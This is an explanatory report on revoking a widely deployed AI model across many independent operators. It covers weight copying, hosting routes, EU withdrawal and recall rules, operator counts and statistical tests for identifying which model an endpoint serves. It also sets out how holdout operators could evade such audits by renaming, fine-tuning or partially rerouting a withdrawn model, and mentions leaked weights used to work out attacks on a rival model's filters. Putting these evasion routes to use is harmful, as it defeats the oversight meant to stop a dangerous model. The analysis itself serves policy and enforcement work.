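# Withdrawing an AI model that many independent operators run

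## What does it mean to revoke a model, and who holds each switch?

Revoking an AI model means ending people's ability to use it. The developer, the organisation that trained and first released the model, may want to do this because users have found a way to get dangerous instructions from it, or because it does things after release that it never did in testing. A government may also demand it. One recent case is the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

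Revoking a popular model is complicated because it runs in many places. Its developer runs it, cloud companies run it under contract, and if the developer has published the model for download, anyone with suitable machines can run it too. Each is an operator, meaning it runs a copy of the model and can decide whether that copy answers requests. When one operator switches off its copy, the others keep working.

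### Weights, inference and copies

Every operator needs the model's weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes weights as the numerical values that a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. Running the model on an input to get an answer is called inference. Anyone with the weights, the right software and enough computing power can do it without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

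A model's weights are stored in files, so they can be copied about as easily as any other large file. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has published, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at their original precision of two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Either version fits on an external hard drive. The copy works as well as the original, and no files go missing when someone steals a copy.

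Running the copy costs far more. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware this model needs. The weights must fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost roughly $25,000. The two-byte version needs eleven H100s. Long inputs need another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the number to twelve, or about $300,000 before servers and electricity. The one-byte version needs eight. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and some run on a personal computer.

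Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data), compress it or merge it with another model, all for much less than the cost of training one from scratch. The original and the models derived from it form a model family, and a dangerous ability in the original may well survive in the others.

### One request, five routes

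A small firm's accountant might want a model to summarise a long contract. The text of the request is the same however the firm sends it, but the route determines whose machines run the model.

If the firm subscribes to the developer's own service, the text travels to servers under the developer's control, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can refuse to serve this accountant or anyone at all. If the developer rents the servers, their owner can also cut off access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that cloud companies own the large clusters on which most AI models run, and could help to detect harmful deployments and shut them down.

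A firm may get the model through the cloud company that already provides its storage, and that company then manages its account and billing. Some cloud companies reach the model only through the developer's API, so they lose access when the developer closes the connection. Others have the weights on their own machines, so the developer has to ask them to withdraw the model. Whether they must comply, and by when, depends on their contract with the developer.

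The accountant may never deal with an operator, because the model sits behind a bookkeeping app or a gateway, a service that routes requests to several models. Such a reseller holds no copy of the model. It buys access from an operator and sells it on, so it loses that access if the operator closes its account. The operator sees the reseller as one customer, though thousands of people may be using the model through it. O'Brien and colleagues note that these second-order users are hard to identify unless resellers check who their customers are and share the data. A gateway with accounts at several operators can also send its requests to another operator if one cuts it off.

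With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the firm can turn to a hosting company that has downloaded the file and sells inference. The developer then plays no part in running the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, assigns such hosts a large share of the responsibility. A company that runs inference for its customers can monitor how they use the model and enforce its terms, but it can do neither when someone downloads the file and runs it elsewhere. The host can therefore cut off the firm as easily as a developer could on its own service, but it cannot stop the firm from moving to a competitor that has the same file.

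A firm can also download the weights and run the model on a computer in its own office, so that its requests never leave the building. Solaiman and colleagues list the advantages: privacy, freedom to adapt the model, the same version for as long as the firm likes, and no dependence on anyone outside. For the same reasons, nobody outside can revoke a copy on the firm's own computer. If the firm runs the model on rented machines, the cloud company can still cut it off, provided it knows what the firm is running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks on large renters, such as a new customer who takes more than 1,000 chips for three months, which is far more than an accountant would need for summaries.

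Stolen or leaked weights make a sixth route. It works like self-hosting, except that the holder has a reason to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats control as depending largely on how many people have the file. While only a limited group holds it, authorities might still stop it from spreading further. Once it is public, and if the model is small enough to run on a cluster that nobody monitors, preventing its use could become effectively impossible. A leak can also put other models at risk. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, users of a leaked model work out attacks on the filters of a competitor's well-guarded model, and the competitor has to withdraw its product.

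| Route | Who can stop it | How quickly | What the developer can do if that party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer; the owner of the servers, if the developer rents them | As soon as the developer decides; automatic triggers can act sooner | The developer is the party in question, so pressure has to come from customers, courts or governments |
| Cloud platform under contract | The platform; the developer too, if requests pass through its API | As fast as the platform acts, or by a deadline in the contract | Enforce the contract; withhold later models |
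| Reseller | The reseller, and each operator that supplies it | At once for one supplier; longer if the reseller has others | Close the account; ask the other suppliers to do the same |
| Company hosting open weights | The host; the owner of the machines, if the host rents them | When the host chooses | Send a takedown request; rely on the licence, if its terms allow; approach the owner of the machines |
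| Self-hosted copy | The user; the cloud company, if the user rents | When the user chooses, or when the cloud company identifies the model | Very little; download sites can remove the file, which only stops new copies |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Whoever holds them; a cloud company that finds them on its machines | Only after someone has found the copy | Go to the police; ask cloud companies to look |

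The speeds are inferences from who controls the machines, not measured times. The lower rows also group together cases where takedown requests can achieve different amounts. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A twelve-GPU model serving thousands of customers has a hosting provider that someone can contact, while a compressed version on a laptop does not.

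### Withdrawal and recall

The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which also has to reach systems people already have. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". Recall is "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. A provider is roughly whoever develops the system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The Act has since added definitions for small and mid-sized companies, but the amended *Article 3* keeps the wording of both terms.

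These definitions apply to an AI *system*, the product that people use, but the concern is usually the model inside it, and one model can be part of many systems. The Act also defines "operator" more broadly than this report does, to include importers and distributors that may not run any model or system themselves.

The distinction between withdrawing a model and recalling it matters little on the developer's own service, where closing the connection turns away new customers and cuts off existing ones at once. It matters a great deal for open weights. Taking the file off Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, is a withdrawal. A recall would have to reach the copies that people have already downloaded, and NTIA says developers cannot rescind access to weights they have released, because holders can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model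 Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to close. Partnership on AI says the developer of an open model also cannot decommission the systems that others have built on it.

### Measures short of shutdown

A US Senate hearing had already discussed recalling AI models in 2023, but O'Brien and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. They took its stages (prepare, monitor, act, recover) from cybersecurity and much of its toolkit from an earlier paper on extreme risks by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. They use "deployment corrections" to mean anything a developer does to restrict a model after release, and they sort these measures into five groups.

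A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking particular people or groups, or by serving only an approved list. It can limit volume by capping the number of users, applications or prompts per hour. To limit capabilities, it can filter the model's outputs, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or try to train a dangerous skill out of it. It can limit uses by barring the model from high-stakes applications or cutting off its access to web browsing and other tools. Shutdown ranges from pulling the model off the market, through cutting power to part of a data centre, to deleting the model, and a developer can add a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve a return.

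There are so many steps because a full shutdown breaks whatever customers have built on the model, which in some industries could cause deaths. A company with no milder option may therefore put off acting at all. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica in three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate longer over models built into many products. In one of their examples, there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the current model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

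Their advice to developers is mostly about what to settle in advance. Developers should keep control over access to the model and require any partner that has the weights to carry out corrections the developer decides on. Contracts with downstream users should name these corrections as permitted actions. Customers in critical fields should have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Service contracts often promise minimum uptime, and an exception for emergencies would spare the developer the pressure to put a dangerous model back online too soon.

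These restrictions work only if somebody upstream still controls access, and O'Brien and colleagues say they are largely unenforceable for open models. A cloud platform or hosting company could apply most of the same limits to its own customers if it wished, or if a contract obliged it to, but a user who hosts their own copy can leave out an output filter. Ansari reaches a similar result in *Beyond Training* (2026). He rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point of inference, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in use. That readiness holds only where the party serving the model cooperates and the users have low to medium skill. He rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that serves the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater reviewed seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

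### What has taken up the idea since

The paper has had modest uptake in research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among its references. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, has a category for restricting or pausing deployment, with examples such as halting a system in one country or suspending a rollout, so companies and governments do use the intermediate steps.

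The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits its signatories to restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" when its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Act uses "withdraw" and "recall" for AI systems, and the Code applies them to models. The Code also gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, which includes holding back the weights from public download at first. Signatories must protect the weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts the chapter as a way for providers of the riskiest models to show that they comply with the Act.

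The shared procedure that O'Brien and colleagues asked for is still missing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds existing incident response models poorly suited to frontier AI. It calls for playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or roll a model back. Providers, deployers and regulators would each have their own version, and the playbooks would be tested in exercises before being widely adopted.

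## How many operators run the same model, and can they be found?

Whoever coordinates a model's withdrawal needs a list of its operators. The developer of a closed model has one, because it decides which cloud companies get the weights. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model, so researchers have to use downloads, derived models, companies' advertised services and internet scans to estimate how far it has spread.

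### Downloads and derived models

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more downloads than any other open-weight family. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face by March 2026, against 476.0 million for Meta's Llama. They define a download as any request to the servers that hold the model files, so a software team whose automated tests fetch a model every night adds a download every night. They say that bots and automated pipelines like this one inflate the totals, particularly for small models.

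Other errors make the count too low. A cloud company can download a model once, store the file and serve thousands of customers from that copy. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

The figures from August 2026 are much larger. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for Qwen. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* checked the claim against a Hugging Face report published a day earlier, which put Qwen's downloads at 2.045 billion for 2026 alone. Fortune (2026) cited the same report for figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

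Hugging Face's figure for part of one year is thus more than twice Lambert and Brand's figure for over two years. Growth explains only some of the gap. Lambert and Brand count 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, and seven months at that rate would total about 1.1 billion. The rest is probably due to scope, since they track about 1,500 models that write text and leave out image generators and models that index text for search engines. *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)* used Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, and calls the public figures less precise. AI World notes that the public data include repeated downloads by people trying to boost a model's numbers.

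Models derived from a withdrawn model may stay online, because each is a separate file. Hugging Face counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, about half the number Alibaba claims. Constellation Research quotes the report as saying 180 to 210 more appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026.

A table on Hugging Face with a somewhat lower total, 134,553, breaks them down by type. Of these, 94,320 are adapters, small files of changes that work only together with the original model. Another 28,908 are fine-tuned models, and 9,564 are quantized models, which are compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits. If the original disappeared from the site, the adapters would be useless to anyone who had not saved a copy of the original, while the roughly 38,000 fine-tuned and quantized models would mostly go on working. The counts leave out derived models that lack a tag naming their parent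 model.

### Companies that sell the same model

Hosting companies are the easiest operators to find because they advertise. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin examined nine companies that sold access to four Llama models through 31 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests for a particular model (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

*API-TAIL (2026)*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists endpoints for two newer models on the gateway OpenRouter: 21 for Qwen3.8-27B and at least 15 for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The number of hosts could be higher, since some companies sell only directly to customers and not through OpenRouter, or lower, if one company runs several endpoints.

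Commercial use is also a poor guide to the use of older models. Lambert and Brand found in OpenRouter's data that Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although the data cover only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's Llama still ranked first on privately run servers.

### Scans for exposed servers

That ranking comes from a search for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on a user's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for these open servers.

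SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), China had a little over 30% of the hosts. Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third among model families by every measure the researchers tried. Both Llama and Qwen2 ran on 40,694 hosts, or 23%. Nearly half of all hosts used the same compressed format, which stores most weights in about 4 bits each.

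The total of 175,108 hosts probably overstates the number of lasting operators. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once in the 293 days. If the scan identified hosts by internet address, as scans usually do, it would also count a home computer several times as its address changed. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times and produced 76% of all observations. That 23,000 is the better estimate of how many servers an investigator could expect to find again.

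However, the scan misses far more than it double-counts. It cannot detect copies of Ollama left on their default setting, servers behind a company's firewall, or other software that does the same job. Nobody knows how many of these exist. The scan also relies on what each server reports about itself, and the server's owner can rename a model.

Finding a server does not always identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% or 19% of hosts, depending on the method. By network type, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, so probably no cloud company could switch them off.

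### How size limits the number of operators

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits stored for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights needs 525 gigabytes and one with 8 billion needs 4 gigabytes. The table applies this formula to models of several sizes, using the 80-gigabyte H100 as the standard GPU.

| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | H100s for the weights alone | Who could run it |
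|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, almost empty | Anyone with a recent laptop |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | Anyone with a powerful laptop or a good gaming PC |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | A small firm, or an enthusiast with an expensive workstation |
| 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 | A university department, or a company with its own GPU server |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 | Hosting and cloud companies, large organisations, or anyone who rents a server with eight GPUs |

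These figures are minimums because they leave out working memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 115 for working memory with the largest model in the table. At the price of $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues used, the GPUs alone cost $200,000. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, such as 37 billion of the 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, but all the weights still have to be stored. A user can keep some of them in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

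Many people run the smaller models privately. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, runs the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8 on his laptop. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In the SentinelLABS scan, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts, and the two smaller groups were nearly as common.

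Memory requirements also give a rough check on download counts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. Running it takes about 60 gigabytes of fast memory, more than nearly all personal computers have. It is unlikely that 3 million new people a month had such a machine, so most of these downloads were probably repeats, automated tests or downloads by people who never ran the model.

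A trillion-weight model is much easier to withdraw than an 8-billion-weight one, because most of its users would reach it through a few dozen companies and most others would have to rent machines from a cloud company. But its size does not stop anyone from storing the file until they can afford to run it.

### Comparing an endpoint's answers with a reference

Investigators who find an endpoint still have to establish which model it runs. The advertised name is weak evidence. Research on this question mostly started with customers' worry that a host might sell a cheap model under the name of an expensive one or compress a model without telling anyone.

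Gao and colleagues treat it as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, a trusted copy of the model that the endpoint claims to run. In most of their simulations there were 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and about ten answers to each prompt from either side. The tester then compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Call this count k. For reference answers r and r′ and endpoint answers e and e′, the distance is

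D = average k(r, r′) + average k(e, e′) − 2 × average k(r, e)

The first two terms measure how much each side's answers resemble one another, and the last term measures how much they resemble the other side's. Suppose two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 10 on average, D is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, as expected from the same model. If they match at only 6, D is 10 + 10 − 12 = 8.

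Chance can produce a small distance, so the tester needs to know how large a distance is too large. One way is to pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and see how often the random sets differ as much as the real ones did. In the simulations, Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that an endpoint running the unmodified model would fail 5% of the time. The test then detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, so it caught the typical change about three times in four.

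The test does better when the host has swapped in a different model. In a harder version, which compared letters instead of tokens, it caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between two Llama models. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to the 31 commercial endpoints, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Compression or a software mistake could also explain a difference, so the result does not show that the hosts were cheating.

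*API-TAIL* deals with a weakness in this approach, which is that honest hosts run the same model with different settings. They may change the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, penalise repetition, or add their own hidden instructions. A strict test flags these hosts, and a test loose enough to accept them can miss real substitutions. A dishonest host may also send only a fraction of its requests to the cheaper model.

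*API-TAIL* uses a local copy of the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer is under that model. It then picks the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the honest differences between endpoints, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. On 26 ordinary endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, one in ten of which went to a substitute, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. TokenRhythm's researchers also ran two rival tests, one from Gao and colleagues and one that *DiFR (2025)* describes as checking how an endpoint's answers rank against about 100 answers from a local copy. They tried these only on answers of at most 30 tokens, with one substitute for each of the two models. After they loosened both tests to accept the same range of honest settings, neither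 caught the substitutions, while *API-TAIL* caught them 33% of the time for Qwen and 89% for Gemma. TokenRhythm developed *API-TAIL* and adapted the rival tests itself.

After a withdrawal, an operator could tell its customers that it has moved to a new release while still answering some requests with the old one. One of the hard cases resembles this. With Qwen3.8-27B as the claimed model and its predecessor answering one request in ten, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on the request settings and on who hosted the old model. When a quarter of the requests went to the old model, one combination of settings and host still went undetected 93% of the time.

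The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You? (2026)*, a paper on auditing gateways, is fairly good at distinguishing a different base model from the same model at a slightly different temperature. It flagged the former 78% of the time and the latter 8% of the time.

### Fingerprints and mislabelled services

A fingerprint test shows which known model an endpoint most resembles. The tester sends specially chosen prompts and compares the answers with a database of answers from many models. One such tool, LLMmap, picks the nearest entry in its database.

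In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap to test what they call shadow APIs, services that resell models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission and without disclosing where they get their access, often in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. A service that advertises GPT-4o-mini but apparently runs a small Qwen model would look like a reseller of GPT-4o-mini when it is in fact an operator of Qwen.

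To measure the two tests' error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three that secretly ran a different model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because they come from only six endpoints, all running models the researchers chose.

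In field tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap matched the GPT-5 advertised by two services to GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion weights. But on a hard mathematics test, the two endpoints scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, which seems far too good for a model that small. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports an identification but doesn't prove it. A tool that has to pick the nearest known model can be wrong when the right model is missing from its reference set or runs in an unusual way.

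Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing, so even a correct fingerprint would often have left an investigator with no one to contact.

### Searching for a withdrawn model

These studies mostly check whether an endpoint runs the model it advertises. After a withdrawal, investigators would be looking for operators that still run the model, and those operators would have good reason to give it another name. The same comparison can still help, but investigators would now suspect an endpoint when its answers match those of the withdrawn model.

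Using Gao and colleagues' test to find a withdrawn model swaps its two kinds of error. A missed difference now leads to a false accusation, so the 25% of Llama swaps that the test missed would become accusations against hosts running a related model that nobody had withdrawn. An endpoint would also be cleared whenever the test detected a difference, even if the difference came only from compressing the withdrawn model or training it a little more.

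Fine-tuning would make an operator who keeps running a withdrawn model harder to catch. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after one pass through them (42 small updates) their test distinguished it from the original more than half the time. The test detected the change even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This helps a customer check whether a host has altered a model, but an investigator looking for the withdrawn model would wrongly rule out a copy that the test found to be different.

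Investigators could use the distance D to look for endpoints that are close to the withdrawn model instead of identical to it, since models from one family usually lie close together. But Gao and colleagues found that the Llama-3 8B served by Perplexity, an AI search company, was about 0.03 from Meta's original on their scale, as far as the original was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A cut-off loose enough to include Perplexity's version would also have included models unrelated to Llama.

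Fingerprinting suits this task better because it already works by finding the nearest model. But Zhang and colleagues measured fingerprinting error rates on unmodified models, so those rates don't cover fine-tuned copies. Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origin as an open technical problem for open-weight models.

These methods also need a reference for the withdrawn model. If the weights were open, a saved copy is enough. If the model was closed, an outside investigator must have collected its answers while it was still on sale. *KBF (2026)*, a paper on fingerprinting models by the limits of their knowledge, collected answers this way through OpenRouter. After the withdrawal, only the developer and anyone else who still holds the weights can produce new answers.

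All of this requires an endpoint that outsiders can query. A company that runs the model only for its own staff has no public endpoint to test, so investigators would have to learn of its copy from an employee, a supplier or the cloud company that rents it the machines.

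## Why might operators fail to switch off together?

An investigator who has found every operator of a dangerous model still has to get each of them to stop. Even if they all agree that everyone, themselves included, would be safer without it, they may not switch it off. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that each member of a group enjoys the result of a common effort whether or not they helped, and that in a large group one member's help hardly changes the result. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to the others, even if everyone wants it done. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

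Olson allowed that a group can succeed if it is small, or if members are individually rewarded or punished according to whether they contribute, which he called selective incentives. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains why size matters. Someone who acts alone for the common good gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms can also bargain, since each notices what the other does, while among a million people nobody's choice affects anyone else enough to be worth bargaining over.

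A trillion-weight model is easier to withdraw than a small one, both because private machines are hard to find and because a couple of dozen cloud companies can bargain with each other in a way that thousands of private owners cannot. Olson also expected the largest member of a small group to carry most of the burden, because it has the most at stake. A cloud company with a global reputation might withdraw the model and pay for checks on the other operators, even if a small host did neither.

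### Sums, weakest links and single efforts

Olson mostly had in mind goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, but some common goods depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes how the economist Scott Barrett sorted such goods in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, which every country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Barrett calls deflecting an asteroid a single best effort because one capable country could do it alone. Repairing the ozone layer takes an aggregate effort by most countries, though the contributions of tiny ones hardly matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because the disease can return from any country that still has it.

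Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when several farmers each build a stretch of the same flood wall. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. The rule should make people more willing to contribute, because a farmer who builds too low floods his own field too and cannot rely on a neighbour's higher wall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most when only the largest contribution counted.

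That would be encouraging for withdrawing a model if withdrawal followed the weakest-link rule and every operator stood to be harmed. Whether withdrawal follows that rule depends on what makes the model dangerous.

### Three kinds of danger

Some models are dangerous because they give wrong answers. Suppose many health apps use a model that gets the dose of a common drug wrong. Each app that drops the model prevents some of the errors, whatever the other apps do. Withdrawing the model from 99% of use removes roughly 99% of the harm.

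A model may also help criminals who need a lot of computing power, such as a gang that defrauds pensioners through thousands of simultaneous automated phone calls. The harm then depends on how much computing capacity they can still use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on training models across scattered machines, points out that running open weights at scale still takes specialised chips, mostly in central clusters, so authorities know where to intervene. It adds that networks of ordinary users' machines could one day do the same work with nobody obviously in charge.

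The hardest case is a model that can do serious harm even if only one copy is left running, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. That person could get the answers they need from the remaining copy, and a dozen GPUs can be enough to run even a very large model.

| Danger | What determines the remaining harm | What remains after 99% of operators stop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers in many products | The amount of use that continues | About 1% of the harm, if operators are of similar size and their customers do not move |
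| Misuse that needs much computing power | The capacity still open to misusers | Often more than 1%, because misusers move to the holdouts |
| Misuse for which one copy suffices | Whether a misuser can reach any copy | Possibly all of it |

Even in the last row, a partial withdrawal can help. A copy on an honest accountant's laptop does no harm, so the benefit depends on which copies a would-be misuser can still reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. A partial withdrawal therefore leaves fewer people who might misuse the model, but they are the most determined ones.

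### How many copies a near-perfect withdrawal leaves

Suppose a model has N operators, and each complies with a request to stop with probability q, independently of the others. On average, N × (1 − q) of them keep running it, and the chance that none does is q^N. The table shows a model with 5,000 operators, an invented but plausible number, and one that runs on only 20 clouds. The SentinelLABS scan found about 23,000 recurring servers, but they ran many different models.

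| Operators | Chance that each one complies | Holdouts on average | Chance of no holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 99.99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 99.9998% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

A health regulator dealing with faulty doses could be satisfied with 50 holdouts out of 5,000, but the same number could mean failure in the withdrawal of a model that helps to design pathogens. A 99% chance of no holdouts among 5,000 operators would require a refusal rate of about one in 500,000, which no voluntary request is likely to achieve.

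Counting the holdouts can also understate the remaining danger when that danger depends on computing power, because customers move to the operators that still run the model. Suppose all operators together have 100 units of capacity for the model, and customers use 50 of them. Operators with 90 units then withdraw it, leaving holdouts with 10 units, 5 of them in use. If no customers moved, use would fall by 90%, from 50 units to 5. But the customers who lost their supplier still want 45 units, so they fill the 5 spare ones, and use falls by only 80%, to 10 units.

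Spare capacity makes this worse. If customers had used only 20 of the 100 units, the holdouts could have served half of all demand. Holdouts can also add capacity, since GPUs can quickly switch from one model to another. If a holdout in the first example rented 10 more units, use would fall by only 60%.

### What an operator gains by stopping

Suppose one copy of the model is enough to cause the harm. Let H be the total harm, in dollars, if anyone keeps running the model. An operator earns m by running it and bears a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or being among the victims. The table shows what the operator gains or loses in each case.

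| | Every other operator stops | At least one other operator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| This operator stops | 0 | −sH |
| This operator keeps running | m − sH | m − sH |

If another operator keeps running the model, the harm happens anyway, and an operator that stops only loses m. If all the others have stopped, the harm happens only if this operator continues, so stopping is in its interest only if sH is greater than m.

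If the harm H is $1 billion and the operator's gain m from running the model is $10,000, stopping pays only if the operator bears at least one part in 100,000 of the harm. A cloud company that expects to bear 1% would lose $10 million, so it does better to stop, provided the others do. A hobbyist who bears one part in ten million would lose only $100, so they would keep running the model for the $10,000 even if every other operator had stopped.

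When sH is greater than m for every operator, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to stop if all the others will and to carry on if they won't. Everyone stopping and everyone carrying on can both last, but all the operators prefer the first, so they need confidence that the others will stop more than they need punishment for those who don't.

When sH is less than m, an operator does better by running the model, whatever the others do. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Olson's logic as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Unlike those players, however, the operators as a group are better off not cooperating if sH is less than m for every one of them, and the people who suffer are outsiders. An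 agreement among the operators to switch off would not help, because none of them would want it.

A true prisoner's dilemma arises when every running copy adds harm, as with faulty answers. Suppose each of 100 operators runs a copy that does $500,000 of harm, spread equally among them. An operator that stops gives up $10,000 but avoids only $5,000 of harm, so it keeps its copy running. If all 100 do the same, each earns $10,000 and bears $500,000 of harm. All of them would gain from a treaty, but a treaty may not attract many members. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a model by Barrett in which a treaty takes effect once enough parties have joined for joint action to benefit them. That number is the smallest whole number greater than 1/b, where b is what one party gains for each dollar it spends on the common effort. Here b is 0.5, so the treaty needs three members.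 Each of the three gives up $10,000 and avoids $15,000 of harm. A fourth operator would lose $5,000 by joining, so the other 97 keep their copies running.

### The last country with smallpox

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* applies similar reasoning to diseases. It shows mathematically that the last country with a disease may decline to eliminate it even when the worldwide benefits far exceed the costs, because the country counts only its own savings. Success in neighbouring countries can also weaken its motive by reducing the infections it imports.

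A disease is in one respect easier to eradicate than a dangerous model, because it can die out without everyone being immune. Someone with polio infects about six others in a population with no immunity, so the disease dies out once 1 − 1/6, or 83%, of people in each country are immune, even if the rest stay unvaccinated. If a single copy of a model is dangerous, every operator has to switch it off.

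The history of smallpox also shows that countries can agree on a goal and still not fund it. Barrett (2007) estimated in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the worldwide benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs, and said that theory predicted no free riding. Yet the World Health Organization approved, by a margin of only two votes, a budget of $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. In the first seven years, donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Someone would also have to pay to trace copies of a withdrawn model and help customers move, and every operator would prefer that someone else paid.

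### Fines, payments and trade sanctions

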